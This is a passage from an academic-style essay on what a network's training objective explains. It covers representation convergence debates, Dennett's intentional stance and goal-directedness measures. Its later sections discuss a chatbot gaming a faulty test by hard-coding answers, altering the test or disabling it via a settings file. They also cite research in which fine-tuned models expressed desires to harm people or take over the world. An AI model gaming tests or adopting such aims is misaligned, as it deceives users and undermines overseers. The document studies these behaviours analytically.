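Defenders of explaining networks by their training can reply that the objective was meant to be only part of the explanation. Lillicrap and Kording's recipe, for example, also includes the architecture and the learning rule, and knowing these lets an analyst predict more. In the toy example, a whole line of solutions minimizes the loss on the data, but gradient descent starting from zero reaches only (1, 2).

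A training process's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In the best cases, an analyst can work out this bias before looking at the network's behaviour. For example, anyone who understands convolutional networks could have predicted that they would not use location to tell stars from moons. Singular learning theory tries to make such predictions more generally, using free energy to predict which solution a Bayesian learner would favour.

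The larger account can also predict how much copies will vary. Suppose the two starting weights in the toy model are each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction (1, 2), so training leaves the part of the starting weights at right angles to it unchanged. Every trained copy outputs 5 on the training example, but on the input (1, 0) the outputs vary across copies, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.89. To predict a particular copy's output on (1, 0), the analyst would need to know its starting weights.

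Nobody can yet do this calculation for real networks except in special cases. D'Amour and colleagues do it for networks with a single hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. As these networks grow, two copies with different random hidden weights come to have the same error on ordinary inputs. Yet a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one copy, can triple that copy's error and leave the other's almost unchanged. For a network like BERT, analysts usually learn the inductive bias by training copies and observing their behavior, and an explanation built from those observations can be criticized as a just-so story.

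The more details about training an analyst adds to an explanation, the less the objective contributes to it. With the exact code, data and random seed, the analyst could in principle predict everything the network does by rerunning the training, but that would produce another copy of the network without explaining it.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest reducing the variation by using either architectures with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They point out that children develop similar grammars despite hearing very different sentences. Either change would let an analyst infer more about each copy from the training recipe, but only the change to the data would let them infer more from the objective itself.

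### What the objective still settles

For text prediction, we can calculate how much models with a low loss can differ. Suppose a model's average loss per token is ε above the lowest possible. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability it gives to any set of next tokens differs from the true probability by at most √(ε/2) on average. If ε is 0.02, this limit is 0.1, so the probabilities from two models with this loss are within 0.2 of each other on average, whatever their architectures, optimisers and seeds.

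This guarantee covers the training distribution as a whole. If a kind of input makes up a fraction f of it, the excess loss on that kind could be as high as ε/f. For an input type that makes up half of the training text, the limit on the average error rises only from 0.1 to 0.14. For one that makes up 1%, it rises to 1, which allows any answers at all. (For a large language model, ε is unknown.)

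So the objective alone can explain much about how a well-trained network treats common inputs, but very little about how it treats rare ones. It can also help an analyst find the inputs on which copies might disagree. In the toy example, these are all the inputs that aren't multiples of (1, 2), and the analyst can identify them without training anything.

Finding out how a given copy of a network handles kinds of input missing from its training data requires testing that copy. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth. A clinic could identify the fifth type as a risk from the list of cameras used in training, but could not use that list to choose which copy to install.

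## Does the objective fix a network's internal structure?

A loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it can constrain the internals only through them. For example, if two inputs require different forecasts, an optimal network must process them differently somewhere. Separately trained networks also share internal structure that their forecasts don't require. Researchers disagree about how much the networks share and whether the training objective is the reason.

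### What an optimal predictor must keep apart

The coin network's optimal forecast after 5 ones in 32 flips is 6/34, whatever their order. The network can forget the order, but it must retain enough to work out the forecast. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, argue that the internal activity of an optimal predictor should therefore contain a predictive sufficient statistic. This is a summary s of the history that leads to the same forecast as the whole history:

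p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | s(x₁…xₙ)).

The idea comes from statistics. In an example from *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, a statistician can learn as much about a bell curve's mean from the average of a sample as from the whole sample.

For the coin network, the number of ones and the number of flips are enough. So is any other pair of quantities from which these can be recovered, such as the number of ones and the number of zeros. A network that stored every flip in order could also be optimal. The objective therefore sets a minimum on the information inside the network, but doesn't determine its format or rule out extra information.

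Zhang and colleagues looked for this information using probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. They trained transformers on data generated by hidden causes and recovered the distribution over those causes, even for some out-of-distribution inputs. In large language models, they recovered the mixture of topics that a standard statistical method assigns to a document. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

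The equation covers only the next flip, so it is a weaker requirement than it may seem. A history of 2 ones in 15 flips and a history of 5 ones in 32 both give a forecast of 3/17. But if the next flip is a one, the forecasts become 4/18, or about 0.222, and 7/35, or 0.200. A network that reads one flip at a time and keeps only a summary must therefore distinguish the two histories before that flip. A transformer doesn't have to, because it can look back at the earlier flips when it makes the later forecast.

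### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, made a more detailed prediction about a network's internals. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't yet know the position in the cycle gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 that the next symbol is the random bit and 1/3 that it is the fixed 0.

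This distribution over the hidden states is called a belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after a symbol x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Anyone who knows the process can calculate all the points an optimal observer would visit, without training a network.

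For a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the belief states. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

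This result is less surprising than it looks, because belief states that are far apart in Mess3 also lead to different forecasts for the next symbol. A network that represented only those forecasts would show much the same pattern. The researchers' other process is a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third that indicates whether they differed, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast for the next symbol. The predicted geometry was missing from the final layer but appeared when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers. Distances between the network's representations of the belief states matched the true distances with an R-squared of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R-squared of only 0.31.

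The transformer therefore kept apart histories that it didn't need to distinguish for its next forecast. Shai and colleagues point out that such distinctions can disappear before the final layer, where only the next forecast matters. Working them out early may help the network with later forecasts, but a transformer can predict optimally without doing so, because it can go back to the original symbols. Optimal prediction doesn't require the linear format either. The theory of optimal prediction gave an excellent guess about the internals, but the experiment was needed to test it.

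### Classes at equal angles

In image classifiers, the objective appears to affect the format as well. Papyan and colleagues described this case in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). The terminal phase begins when a classifier stops making mistakes on its training images. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) explains that the log loss keeps falling during this phase because the network can still become more confident.

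During this phase, the last layer's activity for all the training images of a class converges to the class average. Measured from their common centre, the averages become equally long and separated by equal angles. The weights that turn this activity into class scores line up with the averages, and the network eventually assigns each image to the class whose average is nearest.

The angle follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are C averages of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between any two is c. Because they are measured from their centre, they sum to zero, so the squared length of the sum is

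C + C(C − 1)c = 0,

which gives c = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees. No ten arrows of equal length can have a lower average cosine, since a squared length is never negative.

The log loss pushes training towards this arrangement. If the lengths are fixed and the weights line up with the averages, bringing two classes closer together raises the loss by more than moving two others apart lowers it, so equal angles give the lowest loss. The loss penalises mistaking a cat for a dog as heavily as mistaking a cat for a lorry, so once collapse is complete, the averages for cats and dogs are as far apart as those for cats and lorries.

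The result has limits. *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective* (2024) states it for balanced datasets, which have the same number of images in each class. The result describes only the last layer's activity on training images. Rotating all the class averages and the weights together would leave every output unchanged, so the objective doesn't determine which direction represents cats. Collapse also doesn't show how the network recognises them. A network that distinguished stars from moons by their location could collapse just as completely as one that used their shape.

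### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Pictures and captions correspond to the shadows, and a network that learns to predict either well enough is supposed to end up representing the world that produced them.

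Two networks rarely have matching units, or even the same number of units, so researchers can't compare their activity directly. They compare how each network relates a set of inputs to one another. Huh and colleagues mainly use nearest neighbours. For each input i, they find the k inputs whose representations are closest to its own in network A, and do the same in network B. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are these two sets, the score is the average over all inputs of

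(number of inputs in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) / k.

With k = 10, two networks score 0.3 if they share three of their ten neighbours for every input. The researchers compare a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model a set of pictures and the language model their captions.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the similarities themselves. For each network, the researcher makes a table of the inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs, and centres it so that every row and column averages zero. If A and B are the two tables, then

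CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²).

Rotating a network's representations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, and two networks that then match exactly score 1.

The neighbour score and CKA can disagree. Suppose one network places three pairs of synonyms on a line, with one pair near 0, one near 10 and one near 20, and another network swaps the last two pairs. Each word's nearest neighbour is its synonym in both networks, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1, but CKA is only about 0.25.

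Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a range of other visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more. The researchers then compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures represented as similar by a vision model that had never been trained on text. Language models that matched a leading vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

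Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might develop similar representations. First, models are learning more tasks. They cite Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who argue that a hard goal has fewer solutions than an easy one, so systems that achieve it are more likely to be alike. Second, larger models have more capacity. If a best representation exists, two large models can both reach it, while two small ones may each miss it in a different way. Third, training favours simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues expect to matter more as models grow.

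The argument from hard goals is convincing for a network's outputs, because each new task rules out some input–output functions. But many internal arrangements can compute the functions that remain. The argument applies to internals only if something also rules out most of these arrangements.

It is also unclear what the models are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add a problem from the philosophy of mind. An internal state that responds to dogs, and also to horses in bad light, could stand for dogs alone or for both dogs and badly lit horses. Two networks could share such a state, and the match wouldn't settle which of these it stands for. For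 Landau and Keren, that depends on what the rest of the network does with the state.

### Chance agreement in wide and deep networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) disputed these measurements by showing that larger networks can score higher by chance. Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and the activity of each spreads evenly over d dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, their expected CKA is about d/1,023, which is 0.10 for 100 dimensions and 0.39 for 400. Their expected neighbour score with k = 10 is about 0.01, however wide the networks are. Deeper networks can also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers give them more pairs to choose from.

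Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing between pictures and captions many times and recalculate the best match each time. From the shuffled scores they take a threshold τ, which unrelated networks would exceed only about 5% of the time. A score s then becomes

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. As the language models' ability increased, their representations matched those of the vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

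*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper instead compares the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, which is global but can ignore distances. These links were also more similar among better models, even after the correction.

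In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues questioned both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also found a problem with correcting the best match over all layers. The threshold depends on the layer whose activity spreads over the most dimensions, even if the real match is in a different layer. As an invented example, suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the large model now appears to match less well.

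Among the LLaMA-1 language models, the correlation between size and CKA changed from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. Two other families also lost most or all of the trend, while the Pythia family kept it (0.93 before, 0.89 after). When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That is fair, but the results still don't establish the original claim, because two of the families had only three sizes each, which is too few to show a trend.

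The neighbour score also has weaknesses. For one family of models, normalising the activity differently changed the score's correlation with model size from 0.84 to −0.92. The score also depends on how many inputs the researchers use. With 256 pictures and k = 10, the typical vision and language models in Shi and colleagues' tests shared about 9% of their neighbours. With 16,384 pictures, they shared 0.85%. This is partly because the ten nearest of 16,384 pictures are much more alike than the ten nearest of 256, so the networks have to agree on finer distinctions. The agreement expected by chance fell even faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%. The models therefore agree more than chance would predict, but they don't share most of their close neighbours.

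### Untrained networks that agree

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether training causes the agreement by comparing 14 trained language models with randomly weighted copies on 800 reasoning problems. The random copies had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Their neighbour score was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that the shared transformer design makes the models alike at the start, and that training makes them less alike.

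Usama and Chang didn't correct these scores for chance, and elsewhere in the paper the trained models' average CKA lies between 0.83 and 0.90, so the size of the gap may depend on which layers and problems are averaged. A smaller experiment supports part of their result and contradicts the rest. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared one pair, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.81 without training and about 0.01 with it, but the neighbour score rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the disagreement between the two measures to a few units with extremely large activity, which can dominate CKA in a trained network without affecting most neighbours. The test set was small, and the two models have different designs, while most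 of Usama and Chang's have similar ones. At the least, a high CKA between trained models isn't evidence that training had an effect until someone has measured the untrained models.

Usama and Chang also found that the trained models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics was an exception. If models agreed because each was close to the best representation, one would expect their representations to be more alike on the problems that most got right.

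### Same outputs, different internals

Small networks offer clearer evidence, because researchers can work out what they compute. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular (clock-face) addition and found two algorithms. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the "clock" algorithm adds their angles, 270 and 150 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock.

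The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and the midpoint between 1 and 1 is directly opposite, at 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can get the answer from the line. Opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, average to the centre, so a network has to combine several circles. Small changes to the network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks used both. An analyst who knew the objective and the data could predict the right answers but not the algorithm. Comparing how the networks represent single numbers might not reveal the algorithm either, since both algorithms use circles.

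Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw almost exactly the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved small drawing networks by repeatedly choosing the images they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to reproduce those images. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture with no such meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representations fractured because it handles separately what the evolved network handles as a unit. Each network drew only one picture, so the experiment can't establish how fractured a large model is, but it does show that networks with nearly identical outputs can have very different internals.

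A linear output layer is enough to create this freedom. Suppose a network computes two features, and three inputs have the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second input is the nearest neighbour of the first. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it moves the second input to (10, 0), so the third becomes the nearest neighbour of the first. The two versions have the same loss, however much data from the same task is used.

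Shi and colleagues tested what does fix a network's internal structure. They trained many linear autoencoders, which compress an input into a few features and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent from ordinary starting weights, no pair of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the limits they had set, even with unlimited data. The starting weights fix how much each feature is stretched, much as they fix w₁² − w₂² in a network that outputs w₁w₂x. With weight decay, or with very small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 training examples. Image networks followed the theory less closely. With 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, which the researchers had not expected.

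In *Proof of a Perfect Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2025), Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang prove that, in a simplified class of deep linear networks, stochastic gradient descent leads networks of different widths and depths to the same representations, apart from a rotation. Most of the solutions with the lowest loss don't have this property, so the objective alone doesn't explain this result. The agreement comes from the optimiser's entropic forces, which favour some of these solutions over others.

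### When convergence is evidence about the objective

Networks with the same objective may be alike because they share an architecture, an optimiser or data. Huh and colleagues compare networks with different objectives, which makes the agreement more striking but harder to attribute to a particular objective. The objective could still be a cause, because many different losses require a network to distinguish the same things. For example, a network needs to tell a beach from a street whether it predicts captions or missing parts of pictures. This could explain why networks make the same distinctions, but it doesn't explain why the same inputs are neighbours in different networks, since the stretching example changed which inputs were neighbours without affecting any output.

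Changing the objective is a more direct test. Huh and colleagues report that CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with their captions, had representations closer to those of language models than other vision models did. The similarity fell after further training to sort images into categories. The new objective is a plausible cause, though the training images also changed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models with similar objectives have more similar representations.

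Shi and colleagues worked out the effect of changing the objective in a small mathematical model. Their two objectives both train a network to give matching inputs similar representations, but they penalise errors differently. With enough data, both networks put all the distances in the same order. But where one has a squared distance of D, the other has

2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))),

where t is a setting of the objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73, so the neighbours stay the same while the geometry changes. Agreement on the order of the distances took a great deal of data. Among eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of networks had the same complete order after 270 million examples, and 94 did after 17 billion. It is tempting to explain the dispute over real models this way, since their neighbours also agree better than their distances. However, Shi and colleagues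 found that adjustments of this kind explained almost none of the difference between real vision and language models.

The amount of data per input matters too. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. The two kinds of model agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, and errors in ordinary statistical estimates shrink with sample size in the same way. We would expect this pattern if training constrains a word's representation more when the word affects the loss more often. But this is a correlation across words, and common words differ from rare ones in other ways.

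Shai and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the objective than most measurements of convergence, because they could specify the expected geometry before training. The theory predicts different patterns of belief states for different hidden processes, and they confirmed this for two processes. For models of web text and photographs, Huh and colleagues can derive what the models should converge to only for idealised learners. Without such a prediction for real models, researchers can test whether two models are alike, but not whether either has the structure that its objective favours.

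## When does it help to treat a network as designed or as having goals?

An analyst who predicts a network's behavior from its training objective assumes that training has fitted the network to a purpose. Dennett worked out when such assumptions are useful, decades before anyone applied them to language models. His three "stances" are ways of predicting what a system will do, whereas Marr's levels separate the different things to explain about it.

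### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. A player who takes the physical stance predicts the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle for any machine, even a broken one, but for a computer the calculation would be enormous. People mostly use the physical stance for simple breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer won't respond.

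Taking the design stance means predicting what a system will do by assuming that each part does its job, without considering what the parts are made of. Someone who has a chess computer's program can predict its next move by following the instructions. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, as Dennett notes in *True Believers* (1981). The prediction fails if the clock is broken or, in his example, full of liquid helium.

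Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. To predict a chess computer's move, the observer looks for the best one. Dennett thought this was the only practical way to predict the best programs of 1971, which had become too complicated for even their designers to follow. But the method assumes that the program is good at chess as well as in working order, so it fails whenever the program has a weakness. It also seldom identifies a single move. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett estimated that it usually rules out 90% of the legal moves.

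The same person can use the intentional stance to play against a chess computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* notes that people often feel that learning how a chess program searches for moves explains away its intelligence. Dennett would answer that someone playing against the program still has to predict its move by looking for the best one.

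### When a goal is more than a manner of speaking

Anyone can adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards anything, by attributing beliefs and desires to it and using them to predict its behaviour. His example in *True Believers* is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we knew that already and chose the belief and desire to fit. Dennett holds that whether the stance predicts well is an objective fact.

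*Real Patterns* gives a more exact standard. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five bars, with some of the dots wrong. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of the wrong dots can take fewer. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so if nine are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits and the rule a few more. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires describe real patterns in behaviour in the same way, and that our ability to interpret people depends on our ability to predict them.

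By this standard, a network has a goal to the extent that the goal, plus a list of exceptions, describes its behaviour more briefly than the alternatives. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below 20 degrees" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 degrees".

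### Function without a designer

The design stance requires knowing what the parts are for. People design a network's architecture and choose its loss, but nobody decides what the individual units will do. Living things pose the same problem. Dennett imagined explorers who find creatures on a distant planet. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, the explorers can assume that they respond to at least some of the more common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce.

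If we treat training as playing the role of natural selection, the function of part of a network is whatever it does that lowered the loss during training. Induction heads, for example, have the function of continuing patterns from earlier in the input. A researcher can test such a claim by disabling the part and measuring how much the loss rises on typical training data. Some parts may have no function, like the spaces between the arches of St Mark's. The assumption that a part has a function is safest for common inputs. A network's function can also differ from its designers' purpose, for example, if the hospital system repeats the doctors' own worries.

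The design and intentional stances often lead to the same predictions about a network that only makes forecasts. We expect the same forecasts from the coin network whether we describe it as built to forecast well or as wanting to. The predictions differ in unfamiliar situations. Someone taking the design stance expects the system to keep giving the responses that training selected, even if they no longer serve any purpose, while someone taking the intentional stance expects it to find a new way to achieve the same goal.

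### A chatbot with an impossible task

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix a program until it passes ten tests, but one of the tests contains a mistake, so no correct program can pass it.

The closest practical equivalent of the physical stance is to run the network with its actual weights. This gives the exact probability of every next word, but only for one wording of the request. It doesn't show which changes to the request would leave the answer the same. Dennett made a similar point about imaginary Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order. They would miss something if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

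An analyst using the design stance asks which behavior training selected for. If developers rewarded a chatbot whenever its program passed all the tests, the chatbot should do whatever worked in training. Given a faulty test, it might keep editing the program, then add a special case that returns the wrong answer the test requires. If training also rewarded reporting faulty tests, the chatbot is more likely to report this one.

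From the intentional stance, the analyst credits the chatbot with the belief that the test is wrong, and with a desire. If it wants the user to have a working program, it will report the mistake. If it wants the tests to pass, it will add the special case or alter the test. (Rewarding a network for passing tests doesn't guarantee that it will want them to pass.)

The predictions differ most when the chatbot has an option that never came up in training. Suppose it finds an unfamiliar settings file that can switch off the faulty test. If the chatbot has only learned habits, it should mostly ignore the file. If it is well described as wanting the tests to pass, it should use the file, and if it is well described as wanting a working program, it should leave the test alone and tell the user.

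In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report that Google's Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with difficult coding tasks. Some of these outbursts seem to make the models perform worse, so we wouldn't expect them from a model that wanted to finish the task or was rewarded for finishing it. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think the network is imitating how a person would react.

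### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They treat a system as either a device, which responds to its inputs by fixed rules, or an agent, which pursues a goal. (They leave out the design stance.) Before seeing any behaviour, they give the two possibilities equal probability. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + B),

where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and B is the same average over all the devices.

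One test of this method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be described as a device, which chose each move based on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, or as an agent, which took the shortest path to one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. The odds favoured a device by over 200 million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 940 to one when it went straight to a balloon. An agent was also the better description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

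The answer depends on which agents the analyst considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The calculation overwhelmingly favoured an agent if the agents considered could switch goals, and a device if they could not. The method also allows only these two answers. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the probability of a device was 92%, although both descriptions predicted the moves slightly worse than assuming that all four directions were equally likely. A high probability of being an agent therefore means only that the agents considered fit the behaviour better than the devices considered.

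### How much does a goal help to predict?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better than random guessing they can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. To avoid assuming the system is perfectly rational, they consider every level of competence at the goal. For each level, they use the most random behaviour that does that well, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond the goal.

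For a single decision, this model gives each action d a probability m(d) proportional to exp(k × U(d)), where U(d) is how well the action serves the goal on average and k measures competence. (The optimum for reward training has the same form if the reference model chooses at random and k = 1/β.) With n possible actions, the score is

the largest value, over all k, of E[log m(d) − log(1/n)],

where the average is over the system's actual behaviour. With several decisions, the improvements add up.

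MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards cheese on its left or right 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best k is log 2, or about 0.69, at which the model matches the mouse's 80%. The model's average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because k can be negative and avoidance is just as predictable.

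A system scores zero for any goal concerning something it can't affect. This rules out some empty ascriptions of goals, but not all. A system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. The goal has to concern something else that the text affects, such as whether the tests pass.

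Even then, the goal that best predicts behaviour may not be the one that produced it. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for goals of one to four neighbouring squares. The score for the true goal fell as the number of squares increased, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour. The best behaviour was to head for the nearest goal square, so a goal consisting only of those nearest squares predicted it better than the true goal did. Someone who took the best predictor to be the system's goal would think the goal was narrower than it was, and might discover the mistake only if something blocked the nearest square.

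*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also finds problems with looking for goals inside a network, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The paper is right that the score depends on which outcomes and goals the analyst considers. But once these are chosen, anyone who repeats the calculation for the mouse will get 0.19. Dennett claimed this kind of objectivity for the intentional stance. This may be less objectivity than a safety tester wants, since two testers who measure different outcomes can get different scores for the same system without either making a mistake.

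### Consistent preferences in language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for goals in language models' stated preferences. It tested whether their choices across many scenarios fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model chooses the outcome with the higher number. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such function. More capable models made more consistent choices.

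Consistent preferences are unlikely to arise by chance. If a model chose at random in each of the 45 possible pairs of ten outcomes, the chance of a consistent ranking would be about one in ten million. But a program that always chooses the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically is also perfectly consistent. Its preferences are a real pattern, but they depend on the wording of the descriptions rather than on the outcomes. Rewording the descriptions would change this program's choices, but it shouldn't change choices based on the outcomes themselves.

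Changing how a model answers can also affect its consistency. For example, how consistently models chose between gambles depended on whether they reasoned step by step. A utility function fitted to one kind of answer might therefore predict the other kind badly.

Marks and colleagues tested whether preferences appear in a very different format. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one version, heads meant calculating a dice probability and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the network continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which used different tasks and swapped heads and tails, it gave clearly higher probabilities to the preferred task. Before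 post-training, the same network had usually given the preferred task a probability of around 50%.

A good text predictor should give heads and tails similar probabilities, so something from post-training must have affected the forecast. It is natural to describe this as a preference for one task over the other. However, all 50 versions had the same layout and contrasted tasks the model strongly liked with ones it strongly disliked. The result therefore doesn't show whether a detailed ranking of outcomes would carry over in the same way.

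### Goals that belong to a character

A text predictor has to take account of people's goals. Marks and colleagues had a network continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The network wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference. Describing David as ambitious helps us predict this sentence, but that isn't a good reason to think the network had the same ambition.

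Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They attribute beliefs and desires to the Assistant and compare the network to an author. They name Shanahan and colleagues (2023) among those who discussed the idea earlier.

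The account suggests predicting the effects of further training by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training examples. In experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, language models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks later expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. This broad change did not occur when users in the training examples explicitly requested insecure code.

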